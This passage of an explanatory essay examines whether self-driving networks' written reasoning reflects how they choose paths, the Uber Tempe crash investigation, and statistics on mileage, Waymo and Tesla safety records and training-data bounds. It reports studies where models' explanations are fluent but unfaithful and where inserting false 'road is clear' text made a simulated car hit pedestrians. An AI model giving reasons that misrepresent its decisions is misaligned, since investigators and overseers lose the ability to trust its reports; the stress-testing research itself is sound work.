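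Here o is what the car observes, z is the text and a is the path, which depends on both z and o. If the text contained everything relevant to the path, o would drop out of the last term, and changing the text from "keep the lane" to "turn right" would always produce a right turn. Otherwise the network can pick a path directly from the images and write plausible text alongside it. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the network chose the path, and text can be functional without being faithful.

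### Does the text steer the car?

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by comparing each text by hand with the scene and the path. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, 43 of them because they relied on something that was wrong or not visible, such as a car "ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the texts about keeping the lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't match. That left 74 of the 150 outputs with both a reliable text and a matching path. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes to cover many kinds of situation, so the share could well be higher in ordinary driving.

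Mismatches were a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. But a match doesn't show that the text influenced the path, because both may depend on the same images.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber's AV Labs ran driving models in the CARLA simulator and replaced their texts while keeping everything else the same. One model, ORION, had looked very good on agreement, with a speed that fitted its text at least 74% of the time in every type of scene. When the researchers inserted one of its own texts that made it brake on an empty road, the car planned to travel an average of 0.437 metres less over the next three seconds. With the words shuffled into nonsense, the reduction was 0.429 metres, and with the single word "depicts" repeated over and over, it was 0.846 metres. ORION's text does affect the planned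 path, but not through its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on four models, using real street recordings. They deleted the text, swapped in a decision from another scene, or rewrote the decision to contradict the original. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. The table gives the average shift of the planned path in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

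| Model | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Contradictory decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The ORION figures come from a different set of recordings. A contradictory decision affected ORION no more than a paraphrase did, which agrees with the Uber result. Removing AutoVLA's text affected it more than changing the decision did. Yet in another set of scenes, where AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on the described side 187 times out of 202. An investigator who looked only at that agreement would trust the text far too much.

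Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, drives almost identically without any text, but it responds when the text contradicts what it would have done. Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and driving weak because the largest shift from changing the text is only 19.46% of the shift from blanking the cameras. This seems too harsh, because losing all the cameras is an extreme comparison. The contradictory text also moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, more than half the width of a typical lane.

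The Uber group found a strong effect in the same model. When they inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the simulated car travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did without the text. They also placed obstacles on the road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the false text, it stopped every time. Nguyen and colleagues regard these effects as upper limits, because Nvidia did not train Alpamayo on CARLA's artificial images and the model may have relied on the text more than usual.

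In contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalDriveBench* that Alpamayo 1.5 did not change its path at all when they gave it texts prescribing conflicting manoeuvres. They tried this on only one scene, however, so the result doesn't outweigh an average over hundreds of scenes. Both findings could be right, because the text may lose its influence where the images leave little doubt, as the stopped car in the Uber trials suggests.

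Alpamayo's texts can therefore influence the path, but they don't necessarily describe it accurately. In the recordings used by Manalu and colleagues, the path ended on the side given in the text in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This probably overstates the problem, because they judged left and right relative to the car's starting direction. On a road that bends right, a car can move slightly left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was first heading. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks became more accurate when they measured the path against the lane.

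Manalu and colleagues also removed objects that the texts had given as reasons. Encouragingly, the new texts never mentioned the missing objects. But in one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same.

Developers can train a policy so that its text and its path are more closely linked. Most training by reward scores the path and hardly scores the text. When Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo before and after such training on 200 samples, the path often improved while the stated reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a separate network to check whether the text fits the images, whether its steps follow from one another and whether the path fits the text, and they used the results as a reward. The resulting policy responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare,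 artificially altered scenes as a leading existing policy. They also prove that a completely faithful policy would pass every such check, provided the checks made no mistakes. A policy that passes may still be unfaithful, because it could calculate its path in a different way from the one it describes and still write text that is consistent with the path.

### The version in the car

Carmakers also face the problem that the largest models are too large to run in a car. Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, in August 2026. It is due to be reduced to about 2 billion for use in vehicles, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored account of a Japanese industry conference. Engineers do this partly by distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the large one's outputs, and partly by quantisation, which stores each number with fewer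 digits.

A small network can learn to write the same sentences and plan the same paths as a large one while calculating them quite differently. Even if the large model's text influenced its path, the small model's text might not influence its own. All the Alpamayo results above come from earlier and larger models than the one intended for the car. A developer who wants to rely on the explanations would have to repeat the tests on the compressed version, and again after any update that changes its parameters.

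### What the Uber investigators could read

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, records that the road was dry and lit by street lamps, and that the software was controlling the car while an operator sat in the driver's seat.

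The software was modular, and its log let the investigators follow how it had classified and tracked her. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the board found that it "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path" (quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*). Its label for her kept changing, for example between "vehicle" and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking, so the software did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary obstacle and planned to swerve around her. It then reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. At 1.2 seconds, it detected an emergency, according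 to Smart Cities Dive. Uber's developers had disabled the emergency steering and braking because these functions behaved erratically, so the car began only a gradual slowdown and alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

From this record, the investigators identified particular decisions by Uber's engineers. They had written software that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, and that could not brake hard in an emergency. Other engineers could find each of these decisions in the design and change it. The record doesn't show why the classifier kept changing the object's label. If a neural network does the classifying, a modular system is opaque in the same way, though on a smaller scale. But even without knowing why the label changed, the investigators could see that the car should have slowed down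 for an object it could not identify.

Suppose an end-to-end network had been driving and the developer had saved the sensor data, the planned paths and the exact version of the network.

| Question | Uber's modular software | An end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| When did it register her? | 5.6 seconds before impact | No entry, though the planned paths show when it first reacted, if it did |
| What did it take her for? | Changing labels, never correctly a pedestrian | No label, unless the developer kept a detection output |
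| Where did it expect her to go? | At 1.5 seconds, nowhere | No forecast, unless the developer kept one |
| What did it plan? | A swerve, then a gradual slowdown | The saved path at every step |
| Why did it not brake in time? | Rules and settings that engineers can look up | A hypothesis to test by replaying altered frames |

The inquiries would differ most in the last row. Investigators could rerun the saved frames with the bicycle removed, the street brightened or Herzberg moved a metre to the left. They might find that the network would have braked for her without the bicycle, which would tell them something about the cause. But they would have no rule to correct, and they would not know which other people the network would fail to brake for. If the network had also written "the road is clear", they would know that the text was wrong, but they might learn nothing more about why the network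 chose its path.

A replay can also test a fix. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its newer software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A developer could make a similar claim about a retrained end-to-end network, and investigators could check it on the saved frames up to the point where the new version began to drive differently. A pass would show that the network now handles this crash, but it would be much weaker evidence that the network would handle the next pedestrian with a bicycle, whom the developer may not have included in the retraining.

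Other findings would be the same with either kind of software, because investigators can recognize these serious failings without understanding any parameters. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and its self-driving unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan.

### Is good performance enough?

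Explanations may not matter if the cars rarely crash. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because patients could see that it helped. A regulator should surely choose an opaque system over an explainable one if the opaque one kills fewer people. Utesch and colleagues take a related view and suggest adapting the human driving test for self-driving cars.

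This is right about what has been measured. If two systems drive the same streets for long enough and the first has far fewer crashes, explaining the second system's decisions doesn't make it any safer. A requirement to explain every decision could even do harm, because developers could satisfy it with fluent text like ORION's.

Measured performance covers only the situations tested, and a network can do well in those without picking up what matters in the scene. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths on ordinary recordings, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but it answered only 54.9% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Across all the models, the correlation between path error and correct answers was −0.1. With only 13 models, this figure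 is very uncertain (anything from about −0.6 to 0.5 would fit), and a model could drive sensibly but answer written questions badly. Still, the results don't support the idea that a model with accurate paths understands the scene.

Knowing why a network failed also matters because a first correction may not be enough, as with Waymo's cars in construction zones. If developers know which feature of a scene misled the network, they can look for other scenes that share it. Otherwise, they can add the failed cases to the training set and see whether the failures stop.

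Aspirin's record was also reassuring because the drug stayed the same and millions of people took it for the complaints it was meant to treat. A driving network changes with each update, and some of the situations that worry engineers most, such as the tipping truck, are so rare that there is no record of how the network handles them.

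## How many miles of driving would show that a car is safe?

A good crash record is evidence that a car is safe, even if nobody understands its network. But human drivers also cause few deaths per mile. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record can look any different from theirs.

### A record without a death

Suppose that a car has the same small chance λ of a fatal crash on every mile, and that what happens on one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through n miles without a death is (1 − λ)^n, which for a very small λ is almost exactly

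$$P(\text{no deaths in } n \text{ miles})=e^{-\lambda n}$$

A tester wants n to be so large that a car as dangerous as the average human driver would be unlikely to get through it without a death. If she accepts a 5% risk of being fooled, she sets this probability to 0.05 and solves for n:

$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so the test takes fewer miles. A car would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, or 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches the human rate of reported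 crashes.

The 95% confidence means that a fleet with the human death rate would produce a clean record only one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a fleet with such a record is 95% likely to be safer than human drivers.

Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have at least one death in 275 million miles 78% of the time, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would still have one about a quarter of the time. The test can allow for some deaths, but supporting the same claim then takes more miles, about 435 million with one death and about 578 million with two.

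When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet consisted of 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, drove over 4 million miles a week by early 2026. At that pace, its fleet would cover that distance in less than sixteen months.

### Estimating the rate and beating human drivers

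A record with no deaths sets only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, the tester has to wait for deaths. If she counts x deaths, chance makes the count vary by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For a margin of 20%, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

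Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the fleet's, the distance is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The first z is 1.645, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%. The second sets the power of the test, the chance that it will detect a fleet that really is safer. For 80% power it is 0.842. If the fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, n is about 11 billion miles. With the second z at zero, n falls to 5 billion, but the power falls to 50%, so the test would miss a real improvement half the time. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which RAND published a few months before the journal article, gives the same two mileages.

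| Question, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no higher than this, if no such event occurs? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate 20% better than the human one (80% power)? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

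The distance depends heavily on how much safer the fleet is, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the fleet's death rate and the human rate. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles to show. A very large improvement would take far fewer, but the formula is then unreliable because it assumes a fair number of deaths. An exact calculation shows that a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 92% chance of passing a 435-million-mile test that allows one death.

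### What these figures assume

All these calculations assume that the test miles resemble the miles to which the result is applied. RAND's human death rate covers all types of roads and vehicles in the United States, including motorcycles, whose riders die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest. A fleet that stays on the safer roads could therefore have a lower death rate than the average without driving any better than the people around it.

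The calculations also assume that fatal crashes are independent, which may not be true of cars that share a neural network. Koopman and Widen give as examples a power cut that darkens traffic lights, an overloaded mobile network and a faulty software update, each of which could affect hundreds of cars at once. Suppose that such an event happens once per billion miles and kills ten people each time. The death rate is then 1 per 100 million miles, close to the rate for human drivers. If the deaths were independent, a fleet would have only a 6% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Because they come in groups of ten, the chance is 76%, so driving that far without a death is very weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

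The choice of human benchmark can double the required distance. More recent US figures, which Koopman and Widen cite, put the rate at one death per 74 million miles, which would lower the 275 million to about 222 million. British drivers cover 192 million miles per death, so a fleet would need 575 million clean miles to match them. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. If a regulator left those crashes out of the benchmark, on the grounds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a sober driver, the 275 million would rise to roughly 470 million. (This ignores the miles that drunk people drive, which are probably a small share.)

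Newer cars also have better safety equipment than the average car on the road. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, where automatic emergency braking accounts for the whole improvement and the driving software makes the cars slightly less safe. They call this a "risk subsidy". Comparing the fleet with people driving equally modern cars, instead of with all human-driven cars, would reveal it.

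### Does an update cancel the record?

The rule of three assumes that λ stays the same over the whole distance. Strictly, a retrained network is a new function, and no theorem guarantees that its death rate will be close to the old network's. On this view, the count of miles restarts with every update. Kalra and Paddock's journal article adds to the earlier report that developers will probably improve their cars during a test that lasts years, and that proving safety may then take even more miles because the technology has changed.

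As in the construction zones, an update may not even fix the fault it was meant to. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether a Waymo update had stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

Still, few engineers would treat a slightly retrained network as if it had never driven. Bayesian statistics gives them a way to count part of the old record. The method starts with a probability for each possible death rate and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. To carry evidence over from an old version, an engineer multiplies its miles by a discount a between 0 (the versions have nothing in common) and 1 (they are equally safe). If neither version has had a death and she started with no preference among the possible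 rates, she can be 95% sure that the new version's rate is below

$$\frac{\ln 20}{a\,n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}$$

This is the rule of three again, with discounted miles. If the old version drove 250 million miles without a death and a is 0.5, the new one needs another 150 million miles without a death to reach 275 million. If a is 0.9, it needs 50 million.

The value of a is difficult to choose because two records without deaths cannot show how similar the versions are, so the engineer needs other evidence. She could run both versions on the same recorded scenes and count how often their plans differ, or compare how often they brake hard or have minor collisions. Neither comparison is conclusive, because two versions that produce the same plans in a million ordinary scenes may still differ in a rare scene that leads to a death.

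A small chance that an update is faulty can also outweigh a long safety record. Suppose the old version had 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about a tenth of the human rate, and there is a 1% chance that the update contains a fault that raises this to 10. The expected rate is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2, which is double the old rate. Thirty million miles without a death would reduce the chance of the fault to about one in 2,000, because a car with the fault would drive that far without a death only 5% of the time. Driving on the road can therefore rule out a very bad update fairly quickly, although other road users bear the risk in the meantime. If an update only doubled the death rate from 0.1 to 0.2, it would take billions of miles to notice.

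### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the longest driverless record for which a detailed comparison with human drivers has been published. In February 2026, it told the US Senate that its rate of serious-injury crashes was a tenth of the human rate. Its figures to the end of June are even better. They cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

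Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that companies have to file with NHTSA. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, 2023) notes that these reports follow a different standard from police records. Waymo has to report even a scratch, while many human drivers never tell the police about a crash. The company therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, regardless of who was at fault. It takes the human rates from police records and mileage data for the same counties, counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

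| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Death | Not published separately | – | – | – |

The intervals are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages and assume that the human benchmark is exact. They are narrow for injury crashes because Waymo's cars had about 183 of them, compared with the 1,024 that the benchmark predicts. They are wider for serious-injury crashes because the cars had only about three, compared with a predicted 58. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance.

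A wrong benchmark might explain Waymo's advantage. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and gives the same 82%. Airbags also go off whether or not anyone is in the car, so this comparison avoids the problem that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure.

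Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends a lot on the city. Its injury rate is fairly similar everywhere, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is why the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles. The 82% figure is therefore not a reliable prediction for a new city.

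The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. The totals don't show which vehicle hit which, and Waymo gives no information about fault, so other drivers may have caused most of these 88 crashes, or the way the robotaxis brake may have contributed to some of them.

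Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a study of 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that study's main results, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The 2026 figures use the same method on nearly five times the distance, but they come from the company's website. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, although the mileage is Waymo's own count.

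### What critics say about the comparison

Koopman and Widen wrote before most of these miles were driven, but several of their concerns still apply. One is that the average human driver has an older car, so Waymo's better equipment could explain some of the difference. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than these newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so better equipment explains very little of the difference. Waymo took part in the study, which was still under peer review when Waymo described it. But the study uses insurance claims instead of police reports, so if both it and the comparison based on police reports were wrong, they would have to be wrong in different ways.

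Nobody has made an equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo acknowledges this and says it aims to compare its cars with the drivers who are actually on the road. That comparison is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less useful to a careful driver who wonders whether she would be safer in one.

The result also covers only some roads and weather. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and the five cities have hardly any snow. These limits don't make the result wrong for the streets it covers, but it can't support claims about driving on freeways or in snow.

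A good overall safety record can also hide harm to a particular group. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves the number of deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. Waymo's figures are somewhat reassuring, since injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But the figures don't separate out groups as small as children at school buses, and they wouldn't include the reported incidents with stopped buses, which involved no collisions.

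The serious-injury figure is also less certain than its interval suggests. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report says so, and marks it as "unknown" if it has not been able to get the report. Waymo has only about three confirmed cases, so three more among the unknown crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%, which would still be a very large improvement.

Finally, the record combines many versions of the software. Waymo replies that safety researchers normally do this and that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Both points are true, but whether one version's miles are enough to judge it depends on the severity of the crashes. Suppose that one version stays in use for a month and the fleet drives 17 million miles with it. Over that distance, we would expect about 64 injury crashes and 3.6 serious-injury crashes at the human benchmark rates, and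 0.2 deaths at RAND's rate. A month is plenty to check whether the version still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It is just long enough to show a lower rate of serious-injury crashes, if none occur. It provides almost no evidence about deaths, so for those the developer has to rely on the record of earlier versions.

### Which of RAND's thresholds have cars passed?

Waymo has driven farther than all four of RAND's thresholds for estimating injury and crash rates and for showing a 20% improvement in them. The longest is 161 million miles. The comparison is inexact because RAND used national rates and counted injured people, while Waymo uses local rates and counts vehicles in crashes. But Waymo's advantage is so much larger than 20% that far fewer miles would have been enough to show it.

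No fleet has passed the thresholds of 8.8 and 11 billion miles for deaths, which would take about 42 and 53 years at 4 million miles a week. Waymo had driven just under 275 million miles by the end of June 2026 and must have passed that distance within days, but the 275-million-mile threshold applies only if there have been no deaths. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a comparison to tell us much. Waymo says that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it reports them only together with serious injuries.

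The record now includes a death, at least if every death counts. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The Waymo may have been unable to avoid him. RAND's method still counts his death, because the human death rate also includes deaths that the surviving driver could not have prevented. One death raises the threshold to 435 million miles, and any earlier fatal crash would raise it further.

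Most things that prevent a serious injury also prevent a death, so the low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, but does not prove it. Koopman and Widen question how accurately anyone can use less severe crashes to predict deaths, because a single faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes without a run of minor ones first.

### What Tesla's figures can show

Tesla's Robotaxis have driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, less than 1% of Waymo's distance. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.02 deaths over that distance, so a record without a death would be no evidence that the cars are safe. The distance exceeds only one of RAND's nine thresholds, the 1.6 million miles for crashes, which applies only if the cars have had no reported crashes.

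Two million miles could still be informative about injuries. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 6.5 over Tesla's distance. If the Robotaxis had two or fewer, that would be significantly better than the benchmark. The comparison would need crash counts and mileage from the same unsupervised cars, and a benchmark for the streets where they drive.

Tesla has a far longer record for its supervised product and publishes how many miles those cars travel between collisions, but a very large part of that record could be due to the supervising drivers. Suppose car and driver together have one fatal crash per 500 million miles, an excellent record, and the driver prevents 99 of every 100 fatal crashes the software would otherwise cause. Without the driver, the software would cause one every 5 million miles, about eighteen times the rate RAND gives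 for human drivers. Nobody outside the company knows what share of fatal crashes the drivers prevent, so even billions of supervised miles cannot meet RAND's thresholds for a car that drives alone.

The supervised figures could still show whether the product makes its owners safer, if the comparison is fair. Owners may switch the system on mainly on easy roads. Their cars are also newer than average, which raises the problem of the risk subsidy. A fair test would compare the same models on the same types of road with the system on and off, and count crashes that happen just after the driver takes over.

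Miles between crashes are also a poor unit for comparing systems. In Waymo's example, one system goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

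## Can anyone calculate how many training examples are enough?

Crash counts measure the safety of a car that is already on the road, but developers would like to know before collecting data how many training examples the network will need. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program generalises from examples, has a formula for this, but for a neural network it gives a number far too large to be useful. In practice, developers train on more and more data, plot how the error falls and extend the curve to estimate how many examples they need.

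### What the textbook formula gives

Suppose that training chooses one model from a finite list of |H| possible models, and that the chosen model gets all m training examples right. The examples are independent and come from the same mix of situations that the model will meet later. The model could still be a bad one, with an error rate above ε, that got the training examples right by luck. Any particular bad model has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of this, which is less than e^(−εm). The list holds at most |H| bad models, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most |H|e^(−εm). If the developer accepts a risk δ of being fooled in this way, it is enough to have

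$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

A network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each has 320 million bits, so |H| is 2^320,000,000 and its natural logarithm is about 222 million. For an error rate of one in a million and a risk of 5%, m is 2.2 × 10^14 examples. Recording that many camera frames at ten per second would take about 700,000 years.

Checking a finished network takes far fewer examples. Its parameters are already fixed when the tester draws the held-out examples, so the list contains only one model and ln|H| is zero. The tester then needs ln 20 divided by ε (the rule of three again), or about 3 million independent examples without an error, regardless of the network's size.

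The larger number of examples is enough, but it is a very loose upper limit on how many are needed. The calculation adds up the chance that each possible setting of the parameters does well on the examples by luck. Most settings produce nonsense and would never result from training. Many others produce exactly the same driving, because swapping two units within a layer changes the parameters but not the output. The formula also has to hold for every conceivable mix of situations. For Nvidia's steering network of 2016, which has 250,000 parameters, it gives about 550 million examples to guarantee an error rate of 1%, but the network learned to follow lanes from at most 2.6 million images.

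The formula is no more useful for calculating the error rate that a given number of examples guarantees. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 541 million training examples. If a network with 10 million parameters got all of them right, the formula would guarantee only that its error rate is below 41%. For the study's largest network, with 118 million parameters, the limit is above 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing.

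Both the 2.2 × 10^14 examples and the 3 million relate to the network's error rate, not its crash risk. An "error" here is a frame on which the network's output differs too much from the recorded answer, and most such errors are harmless. At ten frames a second, one error in a million frames is one every 28 hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, RAND's figure for human drivers is equivalent to one death per 110 billion frames, so a car with an error rate of one in a million could be very safe or very dangerous. Frames from the same drive also aren't independent. A test car records 3 million of them in 83 hours but encounters far fewer separate situations.

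### Why theory says so little about deep networks

A well-known experiment shows why the size of a network is a poor guide to how many training examples are enough. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced their labels with random ones. A standard image network with about 1.6 million parameters learned all 50,000 random labels without a mistake, but it was right about one time in ten on new images, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also learned the training set perfectly, but it got more than 85% of new images right.

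A formula that uses only the network's size and its training error must give the same limit on the error rate in both cases. That limit has to be at least 90% to hold for the random labels, so it isn't useful for the real ones. The difference must come from the data and the way the training procedure searches, but theorists haven't agreed on how.

Tighter bounds use more information, for instance how precisely training has to set the parameters. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (2017), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved that networks sorting handwritten digits into two groups would misclassify at most 16 to 22% of new images. The measured rate was about 3%. Theorists have since produced bounds for much larger networks, including language models, but the error rates these bounds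 guarantee are in per cent, not in millionths.

Some of these bounds replace the number of parameters with the length of the shortest description of the trained network, which can be much smaller. Waymo's 541 million examples would guarantee an error rate of one in a million only if a developer could describe the whole network in about 780 bits, about the size of 100 letters of text, and all driving networks are far too complex for that.

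### Would training in parts need fewer examples?

A modular system might need less data because engineers can train and check each part separately. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that the reduction can be enormous. Both worked at Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driver-assistance systems that Shashua had co-founded. Mobileye had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it built its products from separate modules.

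They start with validation. As with the rule of three, a tester needs on the order of 1/ε examples to tell a system that fails with probability ε from one that fails twice as often. They say training an end-to-end system probably takes several orders of magnitude more examples, but they don't prove this.

They then suppose that an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. The camera software has to miss a vehicle, for example, and so does the radar software. If T such failures are approximately independent, the chance of all of them together is at most

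$$c^{T}\,p_1p_2\cdots p_T$$

where each p is the probability of one failure and c allows for a little dependence. With three failures of one in a million each and c = 1.1, the product is about 1.3 × 10^−18. Their method can establish the three separate rates, at 95% confidence, from about 16 million examples in which none of the failures occurs. A tester who treated the system as a single unit would need about 2 × 10^18 examples to support the same claim.

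Most of the saving comes from assuming independence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend a similar assumption by pointing out that vehicles in dangerous positions are close and therefore easier to detect, and that a rare type of vehicle is more likely to be at the roadside than directly in front. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but a truck that is tipping over looks unusual for the same reason that it is dangerous. Suppose that half of the camera's misses happen in conditions where the radar fails too. The two sensors then fail together once in 2 million cases instead of once in a trillion, and c is 500,000. To check that c is close to 1, a tester would have to count joint failures, which takes about as many examples as the method was supposed to save.

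They also assume that almost nothing, apart from events such as a burst tyre, goes wrong while every part works. The engineers therefore have to anticipate every kind of failure.

Independent safeguards reduce the number of examples needed in this calculation, but dividing the software into modules does not necessarily provide them. The product rule does not reduce the number for a chain of modules in which any single failure causes a crash. It could do so for an end-to-end network with a separate emergency-braking system, if the two fail independently.

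More recent theoretical papers study whether a learner needs fewer examples if it sees the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. They deal not with driving but with programs that apply the same function T times in a row, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) and the papers that build on it find that leaving out the steps increases the number of examples needed by much less than Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua found. With only final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to T, and *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates a proof that some problems do require that many. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when the learner also sees the steps, the number needn't grow with T at all. If something similar held for a driving system with four stages, training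 it end to end would take perhaps four times as many examples as training it with the intermediate steps shown.

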